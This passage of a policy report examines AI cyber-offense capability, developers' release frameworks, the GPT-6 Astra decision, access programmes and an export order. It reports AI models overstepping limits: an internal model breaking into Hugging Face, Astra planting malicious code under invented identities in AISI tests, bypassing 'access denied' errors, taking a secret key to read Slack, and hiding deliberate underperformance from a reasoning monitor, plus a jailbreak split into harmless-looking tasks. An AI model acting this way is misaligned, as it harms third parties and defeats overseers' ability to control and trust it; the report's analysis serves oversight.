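An independent researcher, clearbluejar, then tried the scanner with two open-weight models that fit on one consumer graphics card. *System Over Model, Tested* reports that both missed the FreeBSD flaw on a first pass over about 50 files. In repeated runs on the file containing the flaw, Gemma 4 31B found it 17 times out of 17, and GPT-OSS-20b's own checks kept the finding in 11 of 14 tries. False alarms were the bigger problem. Only one of the 30 findings that Gemma's first pass rated valid was a real defect, and it was not the FreeBSD flaw. An extra check on whether an attacker could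 reach the code cut the 30 to five. The experiment cost about $12.

Open-weight models have achieved more with better harnesses. *Code-Augur* (2026) used DeepSeek V4 Pro to find a flaw in the encryption library wolfSSL that Mythos had reported first. This took 2.25 hours and cost $1.39. Vidoc Security got only partial results on a wolfSSL flaw with the much more expensive Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, though both models reproduced the FreeBSD find and Opus also reproduced the OpenBSD one.

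*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) shows how much of the skill can lie outside the model. A model with 1.2 billion parameters found all nine planted flaws when it ran inside a harness with hand-written search patterns and a collection of known attacks. Without the patterns and known attacks, it proved none of them. The paper also describes AgentFlow, another group's project, which found ten zero-days in a major browser using an open-weight model and an automatically tuned harness. That took 192 chips running for seven days, which would cost about $65,000 at $2 per chip-hour, an amount a criminal gang or a government could afford.

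### What attackers have done with AI

In November 2025, Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and got into a few. The group split the attack into harmless-looking tasks and told Claude it was a security firm testing its clients. It relied mainly on ordinary hacking tools, but the campaign was new in how few people it needed, because Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work.

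Other cases look more like help with routine work. That same month, Google's threat researchers reported that Russian military hackers had deployed malware in Ukraine that used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model, to write commands for collecting files. A competent programmer could have written those commands in advance. In February 2026, Amazon reported that criminals with limited skills had used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. They got in through exposed login pages and weak passwords, without exploiting any software flaws.

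None of these attackers needed a specialist security model. But published cases probably understate the use of open-weight models, because Anthropic can monitor how people use Claude, while nobody can see what an open-weight model is used for on a private computer.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 came closer to showing a new ability, but no outside attacker was behind it. Commey recounts that OpenAI traced it mainly to an internal research model running with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face then had to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events. Safeguards on commercial closed models blocked analysis of the real attack commands, so its staff used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines instead.

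### How long one restricted model delays an attacker

Commey's model of restricted release treats each route as having a constant chance of success per month, so that the rates add up. Suppose an attacker would wait six months on average for a good enough open-weight model and 12 months for all the other routes together. The average wait is then

1 / (1/6 + 1/12) = 4 months

If a vetted defender needs three months on average to find flaws and install the repairs, the chance that the defender finishes first is

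(1/3) / (1/3 + 1/4) = 57%

If the attacker's average wait is only one month, because an almost equivalent model is already available, the chance falls to 25%. These figures are illustrative, and Commey stresses that nobody has measured the real ones. In Commey's model, restricting access also gives attackers an advantage whenever they find substitutes faster than excluded defenders do.

*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued in June that it is too late to keep such abilities from malicious users. That claim is too strong for exploits, given how badly Kimi K3 did on them a month later. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* asks how much defenders could fix during months of private access, which is the right question for the strongest models. OpenAI's 948 Linux exploits suggest that defenders would have a lot to fix.

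The case for withholding a small specialist model is weaker. Its main skill is cheap bug-finding, much of which attackers can already get from open-weight models and a free scanner. Withholding one such model probably delays a skilled group by weeks, or not at all if the group has its own good harness. The delay is longer for people who want a finished product and can't build one. They include many petty criminals, but also hospitals and small software projects that did not get into the programme.

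## How does a developer decide whether to release such a model?

A developer with a model that is good at hacking can release it to everyone, offer it to vetted customers or keep it in-house. Most large AI companies make this choice under a safety framework, which is a published plan for handling models that could cause severe harm. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers made a voluntary promise to write such plans. Each company sets its own limits, runs most of the tests and decides what the results mean.

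### From a feared harm to a decision

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) shows that the frameworks share most of their steps. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

A company starts by naming a harm it wants to prevent, such as an attack that shuts down a power grid. It then works out what an attacker would have to do, from choosing a target to taking control of it, and looks for the steps that stop most attackers today. If few criminals can write an exploit for a well-protected system, a model that writes one for them could make a severe attack much more likely.

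The company uses this to set a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers stronger safeguards or delays release. It could instead limit training compute, which is easy to measure, but more compute does not always mean more danger. A small security model can be better at finding flaws than a more expensive general one. Limiting the risk itself would be more direct, but nobody can reliably estimate how likely a model is to cause a disaster. Most companies therefore use capability thresholds.

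Developers then test the model, often before adding safeguards, to see the most it can do, again afterwards, and once more close to release. They use benchmarks and simulated networks, and they ask security experts to try to get more out of it. Some also compare how people do on the same task with and without the model's help. The Forum advises companies to combine several kinds of evidence but concedes that nobody yet knows which combination is enough.

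If the model reaches the threshold, the company adds safeguards and judges how much risk remains. It can still release the model, but it needs better reasons than it would for a model below the threshold.

### Four companies' thresholds

The table paraphrases the cyber thresholds of four companies. Google's comes from version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026. Anthropic's and Microsoft's are given as the Forum recorded them in January 2026.

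| Company | Level | What a model at this level can do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | Remove existing obstacles to attacking on a large scale, by automating either whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice |
| OpenAI | Critical | Either find zero-days of every severity and write working exploits for them, in many hardened critical systems and without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal |
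| Google | Cyber uplift level 1 | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI |
| Anthropic | Cyber operations | Significantly improve or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks, for instance by finding new chains of zero-day exploits or writing complex malware |
| Microsoft | High | Give attackers of low to medium skill meaningful help with highly disruptive or destructive attacks |
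| Microsoft | Critical | Give low-skilled attackers meaningful help in finding and exploiting major vulnerabilities, or let well-resourced experts carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets |

OpenAI defines its levels by tasks that testers can ask a model to attempt, while Google defines its level by an effect on the world, which is closer to what people care about but much harder to test. Suppose a model raised the yearly chance of a $10 billion attack from 1% to 2%. That would add $100 million a year in expected harm, but no benchmark could show that the chance had risen by a full percentage point rather than a tenth of one. Google also sets lower "alert thresholds" to warn it that a model may reach the full level before the next complete assessment.

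These definitions all leave a lot to judgement. The Frontier Model Forum notes that companies have not agreed on how much help is "significant" or how secure a "hardened" target should be. It also notes that most frameworks focus on unskilled attackers and leave out expert groups, which could do the most damage. Another open question, perhaps the most important one for cheap bug-finding models, is whether the definitions should cover a model that helps thousands of novices each do a little more harm.

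### The evidence on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI has published an unusually full account of one such decision. On 6 August 2026, after several days of testing the unreleased Astra, it concluded that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Without waiting for proof, OpenAI switched to isolated test environments, strengthened protection of the model's weights, began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, and paused internal projects that did not meet the new rules.

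OpenAI then spent more than three weeks gathering evidence, most of which appears in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench was less informative than it looked, because the benchmark uses published flaws, some of which Astra seemed to have memorized. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different one in the same software from memory. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public after Astra's training data ended. Astra took control of the program far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. It also found and used two zero-days during the test.

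OpenAI's experts also asked Astra to break into a browser and an operating-system kernel, both widely used and hardened. The experts watched for safety problems, but the rules barred them from offering ideas. Astra could run up to 64 helper agents. After 29 hours, it broke out of the browser and ran code on the machine. The experts then realised that their copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, and Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the exploit to the public version. It broke into the kernel in less than 12 hours in total.

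The results of Irregular's outside tests were more mixed. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges that involved finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, while Sol solved 34. Some of Astra's attacks used zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. The rating took some interpretation, since the threshold refers to "many" hardened systems and OpenAI describes expert tests on only two. Irregular's results alone might have supported a rating of High. OpenAI chose the reading that obliged it to do more, which is some evidence that companies don't always choose the convenient answer when they assess themselves.

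### Safeguards for a model rated Critical

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after confirming the rating. The company's framework allows release if the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI had considered several disaster scenarios, including an exploit that spreads by itself, an attack on industrial controls and a break-in at financial institutions that costs billions. For each one, it asked how much Astra would reduce the skill, time, money or effort that attackers needed.

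OpenAI mainly changed the model by training it to resist jailbreaks better. It reports that Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. The improvement is probably real, but the comparison may overstate it. According to the system card, OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreak prompts came from systems built to defeat earlier models, so Sol was bound to do badly on it. But half of the prompts came from an attacking system that OpenAI had not used in training, so it is less likely that Astra had simply learned to recognise them.

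A refusal rate of 91.5% would not be enough by itself. If attempts were independent, someone who tried five jailbreaks on Astra would have a 36% chance of at least one success, compared with 93% on Sol. OpenAI therefore adds filters outside the model. If these caught 90% (an invented figure) of the requests that Astra failed to refuse, the chance on Astra would fall to about 4%. Real attackers would do better than this because they learn from their failures. They can also split an attack into harmless-looking requests and spread them over several accounts, so OpenAI looks for patterns across conversations and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

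OpenAI also held back Astra's strongest functions. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced security work, and Daybreak Blue customers were to get access later. Everyone else got a version that OpenAI expected to be overcautious. The company warned that its monitors might stop legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to security.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation based on an internal report, and the company's leadership made the decision. Outsiders can read only a summary, because the full report contains details that could help attackers. This secrecy is sensible, but it prevents outsiders from checking the most important step, the judgement that the remaining risk was small enough.

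One finding from the same tests makes future ratings less certain. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. When researchers told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so, a monitor reading its reasoning caught less than 11% of the cases, compared with nearly all of Sol's. Astra was following instructions, and there is no sign that it deliberately failed the tests behind its Critical rating, though it would have had to fail them to avoid that rating. But if a later model scored below a threshold, OpenAI would have trouble telling whether it had done badly on purpose.

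### GPT-6 Cyber

According to *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* (Jungco, 2026), OpenAI had rated its previous permissive specialist, GPT-5.6-Cyber, as High but not Critical. The model complied with almost every advanced request in OpenAI's own test, but the rating measures capability, and training a model to refuse less does not necessarily make it more capable. Axios noted that OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber to vetted defenders only days after delaying Astra. The company was willing to release a less capable model with few refusals while it held back a more capable one.

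Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber the Critical rating. A lower rating would have been surprising, because the model is a version of Astra. However, OpenAI could not justify releasing it the way it justified releasing Astra, because Astra's public version relies heavily on refusing dangerous requests, many of which a permissive specialist is meant to accept.

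The case for releasing GPT-6 Cyber depends mostly on who can use it. Shao reports that OpenAI began with a small number of approved customers because of the risk of misuse. OpenAI also says it watches for misuse and blocks high-risk activity, and that it trained the model to attack only the systems a researcher has listed. These are reasonable grounds for a small release, since OpenAI can look closely at what each of a few dozen customers does. But it plans to extend access to everyone in Daybreak Red, and the case will weaken as the group grows. OpenAI should therefore reassess the remaining risk before each expansion, even if the model has not changed.

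### When a model attacks on its own

OpenAI also prepared for harm that involves no malicious user. In July, for example, its own agents broke into Hugging Face while working on hard ExploitGym tasks. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented this. But developers often have to test a model with fewer safeguards, because refusals would hide what it can do. Such tests can therefore be among the most dangerous things a developer does with a model.

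After the incident, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, while it improved isolation and monitoring. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted a large one on 28 August. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a model like Astra even when only employees use it. By contrast, if a model reaches Google's cyber threshold, the company must judge the remaining risk of misuse before releasing it externally, but not before using it internally. Google has separate thresholds for models that might undermine human control, and these do apply to risky internal uses.

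To test whether Astra would behave better, OpenAI gave it the hardest tasks in ExploitGym Honeypot. Sol, without production safeguards, attacked the off-limits services in about 56% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of runs. Sol's rate is about ten times the 5.51% OpenAI later reported for GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model built from Sol, so the two tests probably differed in tasks or settings.

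Astra's clean record covers only two planted services in one kind of contest. Six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the system card's warnings that such a result does not show the model is reliable elsewhere. Another test in the card supports the warning. When Astra met an obstacle during office work, such as an "access denied" message, it tried to get around it in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol.

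AISI found more serious behaviour in its own test, which the OpenAI system card summarises. AISI put Astra in a simulated security challenge where earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left the internet connection on by accident. In some runs, Astra targeted outside open-source projects. It wrote malicious code and submitted it as a contribution, invented identities to deceive developers, and made useful contributions first to win their trust. This happened in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

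Clear instructions, which any customer can write, removed nearly all of the problem, but a company that ran 1,000 jobs like this could still expect about four to go beyond the task's limits. Astra's reasoning often referred to these limits before Astra broke them. Astra also frequently sent requests for permission, but in 27% of cases it went ahead after receiving only automatic replies.

The attacks harmed nobody because other AI models were simulating the internet. Astra often suspected this, but a model's belief that its target is fake is poor protection for a real one. AISI points to earlier security incidents in which models from other companies wrongly described part of their surroundings as simulated and then acted outside their permitted limits. A model would be much less worrying if it attacked only targets it correctly identified as fake. AISI was still running follow-up experiments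 when the card was published.

OpenAI also replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks to see how Astra would handle ordinary work. OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 serious cases for Astra and 73 for Sol. In one of Astra's cases, a user had asked about duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. At Astra's rate, a million tasks would produce about 630 serious flags. These come from the same tendency to treat anything not expressly forbidden as allowed, though most would not involve hacking.

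### How Google and Microsoft assess small models

The decision to release a small specialist depends largely on when a new version needs a new assessment. Google requires a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. It repeats the assessment for a later version only if that version is meaningfully more capable and the improvement could undermine the reasons for accepting the risk. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) applies this rule to the publicly available general model. Google had tested Gemini 3.7 Flash and found that it reached none of the thresholds. It judged that 3.8 Flash was not materially more capable in the relevant areas, so it concluded that the new model was unlikely to reach any of them either.

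That reasoning works for modest updates to a general model, but it applies less well to 3.8 Flash Cyber, because a security specialist is the version most likely to have improved in the area the cyber threshold covers. If the specialist differs from the public model mainly in how much it refuses, testing the public model with its refusals switched off would cover both. If extra training made the specialist better at finding or exploiting flaws, it would need its own test.

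Google's framework also allows it to skip the full assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a small number of trusted testers, if the responsible internal body accepts the remaining risk. This makes sense for a trial of a specialist model with ten partners, but would be harder to defend for a programme as large as Fairwind, which has more than 650.

The same small model could also get different ratings from different companies. In Google's test on its own systems, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber found serious vulnerabilities and exploited one, which comes fairly close to OpenAI's High level. Google's threshold requires added harm on a severe scale, and the company has no lower level for cyber, although it has one for chemical and biological weapons. A model could therefore be useful to many ordinary criminals without reaching any threshold in Google's framework.

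Microsoft describes a four-part assessment of MAI-Cyber-1-Flash. Its red team began with benchmarks for writing malware, finding flaws in critical infrastructure, developing complete exploits and carrying out long tasks. It ran these on an isolated network without internet access, which seems wise after the Hugging Face incident. The team then tried automated jailbreaks. Next, security experts used the model in realistic workflows to see whether several harmless-looking answers could be harmful in combination. The last part was a review by an outside assessor.

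Microsoft does not name the assessor, so readers cannot judge its skill or independence. It says that none of the problems the assessor found was of critical severity, but it does not say how many there were, and some could still have been serious. The model card gives no rating on Microsoft's own scale from Low to Critical. Microsoft also says it started with cautious settings and may relax them for legitimate work, so customers could later use a more permissive model than the one the assessor examined.

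A lighter assessment than Astra's is still defensible for a model that scored zero on ExploitGym, because weeks of expert testing would probably have confirmed that it cannot break into a hardened browser. It would be more useful to test how much damage someone could do by running the model thousands of times against poorly protected targets.

### Companies as their own judges

A developer that rates its own model has a large financial stake in the result. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the developers, acknowledges that a company's internal testers may have blind spots and says the final decision on acceptable risk needs input from policymakers and outside experts.

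To help it decide, OpenAI brings in outside testers and publishes their findings, including embarrassing ones. AISI's test showed the value of this by revealing behaviour that OpenAI's honeypot had missed. But the testers had little time. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, had three days with Astra. It found that Astra's output mentioned being evaluated in about half of the samples at the highest reasoning setting, and concluded that the low rate of misbehaviour was not strong evidence either way. AISI could not finish testing how easily Astra can evade monitoring while working as an agent. The testers could advise OpenAI, but its leadership decided whether to release the model.

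Fixed numerical thresholds would make it harder for a company to rationalize a release. For biology, OpenAI compares many of its scores with numerical reference points, such as the level that the top fifth of human experts reach. Its case for Astra's Critical cyber rating uses no such reference points and rests on an overall judgment of the evidence. Thresholds are hard to maintain for cybersecurity because models soon reach the top scores on the benchmarks. For this reason, OpenAI has already retired two benchmarks that it used for the High level.

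When Google judges the remaining risk under its framework, it may consider what other public models can already do. If a rival's model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards, releasing Google's adds little danger. This is a good argument for any single release, but if ten companies in turn each release a slightly better model and count only the risk their own adds, each release can look acceptable while the total risk keeps growing. The argument is most convincing for small bug-finders, because attackers can already download something similar.

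### Harnesses and prices

A release threshold usually describes a model on its own, but attackers use it as part of a larger system. This difference matters most for small models, which can become much more capable with a good harness (the software that runs the model and connects it to tools).

The frameworks account for this better than their short definitions suggest. OpenAI's Critical level refers to a model equipped with tools, and its experts let Astra direct dozens of helpers. Google says it tests models with suitable software and enough computing power to represent the systems people are likely to build. The quality of the model still matters. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI used the same harness for both of its searches of the Linux kernel, so the newer model probably accounts for most of the increase in exploited flaws.

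The harder problem is that someone may build a better harness after the release, so OpenAI describes its test results as a lower bound. Developers can also easily overlook combinations of models. Microsoft's MDASH uses a small Microsoft model and a large OpenAI one, and each company's tests could miss what the two can do together. Microsoft could check for this by running ExploitGym on all of MDASH as well as on the small model alone.

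None of the thresholds in the table includes a price, although price is what mainly distinguishes small specialists. Suppose a large model exploits 20% of a set of flaws at $1,000 per attempt, and a small one exploits 1% at $10 per attempt. The small model looks far safer because its score is a twentieth of the large one's. But each successful exploit costs $5,000 with the large model and $1,000 with the small one, so an attacker who doesn't care which flaws they exploit would choose the small model.

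Such an attacker would be limited to the easier flaws, and the frameworks mainly cover attacks on hard targets, where cheap attempts may never succeed. Companies also consider cost in ways that their definitions leave out. OpenAI asked whether Astra would make each of its disaster scenarios cheaper to carry out, and Irregular estimated that a successful attack cost about a third as much with Astra as with Sol at the same price per token. Google researchers went further in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), one of the evaluations that the Forum lists. They divided attacks into stages and looked for the stages that AI could make much cheaper.

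A company could build on this by setting a threshold in dollars, such as the average cost of a working exploit for a certain class of software. For the Linux kernel, that figure fell by more than half between OpenAI's two searches. Such a threshold would catch a cheap model even if its benchmark scores were nowhere near the top. The company would also have to keep checking models it has already released, because a model can cross the threshold without changing. If the price of tokens halves or someone publishes a better harness, an exploit becomes cheaper even with an older model.

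## Who gets access, and what say do governments have?

A company that releases a strong security model to only some people has to choose who gets access and what they may do with it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic mainly vet their users. Microsoft limits how people use its small model by putting it inside a product that controls the prompts sent to the model.

| Arrangement | Who qualifies | What they can do | How the company controls use |
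|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Fairwind | Governments, operators of essential services and makers of widely used software (more than 650 partners) | Find and fix flaws with Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber in CodeMender; use Gemini 4 Argon without cyber guardrails | Security staff only, with multi-factor login |
| OpenAI's Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Use general models with the outer filters off | Identity checks, signed statements and monitoring |
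| OpenAI's Daybreak Red | Approved users whose work includes exploits or staged attacks | Use permissive specialists | As for Blue, with further checks for GPT-6 Cyber |
| Anthropic's Glasswing | About 200 organisations by June 2026, mostly in infrastructure or widely used software | Use Claude Mythos models directly | Partners must meet Anthropic's security requirements |
| Microsoft's security products | Customers of the products that contain the model | Receive findings and patches | The product sets the model's tasks |

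### Vetting the user or limiting the use

Fairwind admits only organisations. Flynn lists three priority groups: governments and their cyber agencies; operators of services such as hospitals, power, telecoms and banking; and companies whose software many others rely on. Flynn does not mention Google checking what its partners ask the model to do, though Google may well do so.

Daybreak also accepts individuals, which matters to freelance researchers. OpenAI recommends Blue for most defenders, for work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and checking patches. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance* (Johnson, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber, which is available only through Red, came with stricter identity and account checks, and that it checks in with OpenAI more often when someone requests high-risk work.

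An organisation without the staff to use Daybreak can hire a firm that has access to it. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists partners such as Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike, which can use either tier on a customer's behalf but cannot give the customer access to the model. Approved users can also run both tiers through Amazon's cloud, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026).

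Anthropic combines the two approaches. Glasswing partners use Mythos directly, and a separate Cyber Verification Program gives vetted organisations weaker safeguards on the less capable Opus and Sonnet models. On 21 August 2026 Anthropic also put Mythos 5 into Claude Security, a scanning product for its enterprise customers. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), a customer picks a codebase and gets back findings, each with a severity rating and a suggested fix. Customers never interact with Mythos directly, and a person has to approve every patch. Anthropic is helping other security companies build Mythos into their products in the same way.

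### What each control stops

Identity checks stop people from signing up anonymously or returning under a new name after a ban. They would also have hindered the Chinese state-sponsored group that told Claude in 2025 that it was a security firm. They are much less useful against a dishonest employee at a real security firm.

Since 1 September, OpenAI has required individual Daybreak accounts to use a hardware security key, a small device the owner needs to log in. A thief with only the password cannot get in, and the key will not respond to a fake login page. Some other kinds of multi-factor login are weaker, because a criminal can trick someone into reading out a texted code. No login method helps if malware takes over the user's computer after login.

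Fairwind partners must restrict the model to their cybersecurity, incident-response and penetration-testing teams. At a bank with 50,000 employees, 200 of them in security, this eliminates 99.6% of the accounts that could be stolen or misused. But those 200 people also know best how to use the model for an attack, so the rule protects more against carelessness than against a determined insider.

OpenAI also requires users to attest legally that they will do only authorised work. This makes a lie easier to punish, which should deter a consultancy with a reputation and assets to lose, but it does not physically prevent misuse and will not deter a foreign intelligence service.

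Monitoring can catch an approved user who breaks the rules, but it requires the company to look at what customers do. Suppose, hypothetically, that one session in 10,000 is malicious, and a monitor flags 90% of the malicious sessions and 1% of the honest ones. Out of a million sessions, it would flag 90 malicious ones and almost 10,000 honest ones. Reviewers would have to read about 110 honest customers' sessions for every malicious one, and those sessions may contain private source code and details of unfixed flaws.

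This caused a dispute in the autumn, when OpenAI told Daybreak Blue members that it would soon use data from sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had opted out of sharing. Security researchers were angry because they feared OpenAI would train a competitor on their work. Fouad Matin, a safety lead at OpenAI, then told Johnson that members could still opt out of training and that the company wanted the data only to prevent abuse. That limit is sensible, but users have to trust OpenAI to keep to it.

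A time limit on storage also protects customers. Anthropic keeps customers' data from Fable 5, its public model, for 30 days so that it can study jailbreaks. It admits in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that this policy has "real costs for us with customers". But a thief who broke into the store would find only about 8% of the sessions of a customer who had used the model steadily for a year.

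Offering a model only through a product blocks the most common route to misuse, which is repeatedly rewording a request until the model complies. Customers of Claude Security have nowhere to type a request for an exploit, but an attacker could still pass the list of findings to a model that writes them. Anthropic intends the product for code that the customer owns, but does not explain how it would distinguish a maintainer's copy of an open-source program from a stranger's.

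The restriction also limits defenders. A penetration tester working on an unusual system needs to ask questions that a scanner that returns only findings and patches can't answer. Products therefore suit the routine scanning that small specialist models do, while research and staged attacks still require direct model access and a vetted user.

### Who gets in first

Anthropic launched Glasswing in April 2026. The company lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit, among the first partners, and says it gave access to more than 40 other organisations. In June it added about 150 more, in more than 15 countries. 9to5Mac (2026) reported that these included Samsung and NATO.

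The argument for starting with large organisations is that each repair they make protects many people. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of the partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. When Apple or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw, the update protects everyone who installs it, including small organisations outside the programme. By June, the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity.

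This reasoning works less well for software that no large vendor will scan, such as a control program a contractor wrote for one water utility. Independent researchers, who find many of the flaws in other people's software, also have to wait for access. And small organisations can be easier to attack because they have fewer people to notice a break-in.

Only some volunteer maintainers have access. PHP's maintainers use Daybreak Red, and by OpenAI's count its programme for open-source projects has grown to 41 codebases. That is a tiny share of the projects that other software depends on. A maintainer of a small library may have nobody to write the application, let alone a security team that access could be limited to.

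All these programmes are small compared with the need. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools. Glasswing had about 200 partners in June, and Fairwind had more than 650 in September. Daybreak had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces by September, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). Even with no overlap, the total is fewer than 3,000, or about 1.4% of 200,000, the low end of Anthropic's estimate. Far more organisations benefit indirectly, through products, hired security firms and patches.

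There is much less evidence on who gets refused. The companies announce how many partners they admit and name the famous ones, but not how many applicants they turned down, why, or how long others waited. So outsiders can't tell whether a hospital in Kenya has a worse chance of getting access than a similar one in Ohio. Publishing acceptance rates by country and size of organisation would settle this without identifying any applicant.

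One documented delay followed a US government order that interrupted access to Mythos 5. As of 30 June, Anthropic had restored access only to a set of US organisations. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company was still working with the government on access for other partners, both American and foreign, so acceptance by Anthropic did not by itself give them access.

### Money and public models for everyone else

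OpenAI made its biggest response to the complaint about fairness on 3 September 2026, when it committed $1 billion to subsidised Daybreak access, training and support. It gave priority to water and electricity operators, local governments, small banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers, and hoped recipients would use the money within six months. The programme began in the United States, and OpenAI planned to extend it to partner countries within weeks.

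A billion dollars has to cover many eligible organisations. If the roughly 50,000 community water systems in the United States alone shared it equally, each would get $20,000, enough for about 18 scans of a 100-million-token codebase at GPT-6 Astra's list prices. Most water utilities have much less code of their own than that and would run out of staff before credits, so the training and technical help may be worth more to them than the model. Subsidised access also costs OpenAI less than its list value, since the company sets the price.

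Google has put more than $100 million into cybersecurity funding worldwide. That includes $36 million for 35 cyber clinics, which have given free, hands-on help to more than 1,250 American hospitals, school districts and utilities, or roughly $29,000 per organisation. Unlike a scanner, a clinic can help install a patch or replace an old server.

For open-source software, Anthropic has offered $35 million in credits, and OpenAI values its own credits and direct support at $17 million. Credits pay for tokens, but maintainers mostly lack time. Anthropic earlier donated $4 million directly to open-source security organisations, which could spend it on people. The new fund partly addresses the shortage of time by supporting organisations that write patches as well as those that search for flaws.

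Companies also point out that anyone can do basic scanning with public models. Any Google Cloud customer can run CodeMender with them. This is a useful option because cheap general models came close to the best large ones on Vals AI's benchmark, but it is limited by the models' refusals. A customer who relies on the public Gemini 3.8 Flash, for instance, may get good patches but little proof that a suspected flaw is real. An open-weight model has no waiting list or outer filter, but somebody has to build or install a harness for it.

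### The order to suspend Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They were the same model with different safeguards. Fable was for the public, and Mythos was for a few Glasswing partners. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to both, including those in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it switched both models off for everyone.

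The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department has often sent such letters about chip exports to China, but that no earlier one had been as broad. The government did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg did on 16 June.

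The letter gave two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out:

- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.
- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

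Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's stated reason matched the first ground. He warned that foreign military intelligence users might obtain or deploy the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic says the more specific trigger was that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

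Anthropic tested older and weaker models on the same material. Several, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and all of them, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. If these results are right, Amazon had shown that Fable's filters could fail, but not that Fable gave attackers anything new. Anthropic named the models it tested. It had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the government has not published evidence against it.

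A ban based on nationality was also poorly suited to the problem, because a jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one. The order removed the risk from American criminals only because Anthropic had no way to comply except by cutting off everyone's access to Mythos, including that of defenders who were using it to fix flaws.

Lawyers doubted that Commerce had the power to do this. The order covered the whole world, but the military-intelligence rule covers only a list of countries. A more basic question is whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. US rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sees only the model's answers, never its weights or source code. Commerce had said in guidance from 2009, 2011 and 2014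 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests it did not clearly have that power already.

Commerce could reply that access amounts to a slow release because a rival can copy a model through distillation. The Harvard essay answers that the rule on releases to foreigners leaves out object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though a skilled person can work backwards from it to recover source code. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's answers probably shouldn't count as a controlled release just because a rival could use them for distillation.

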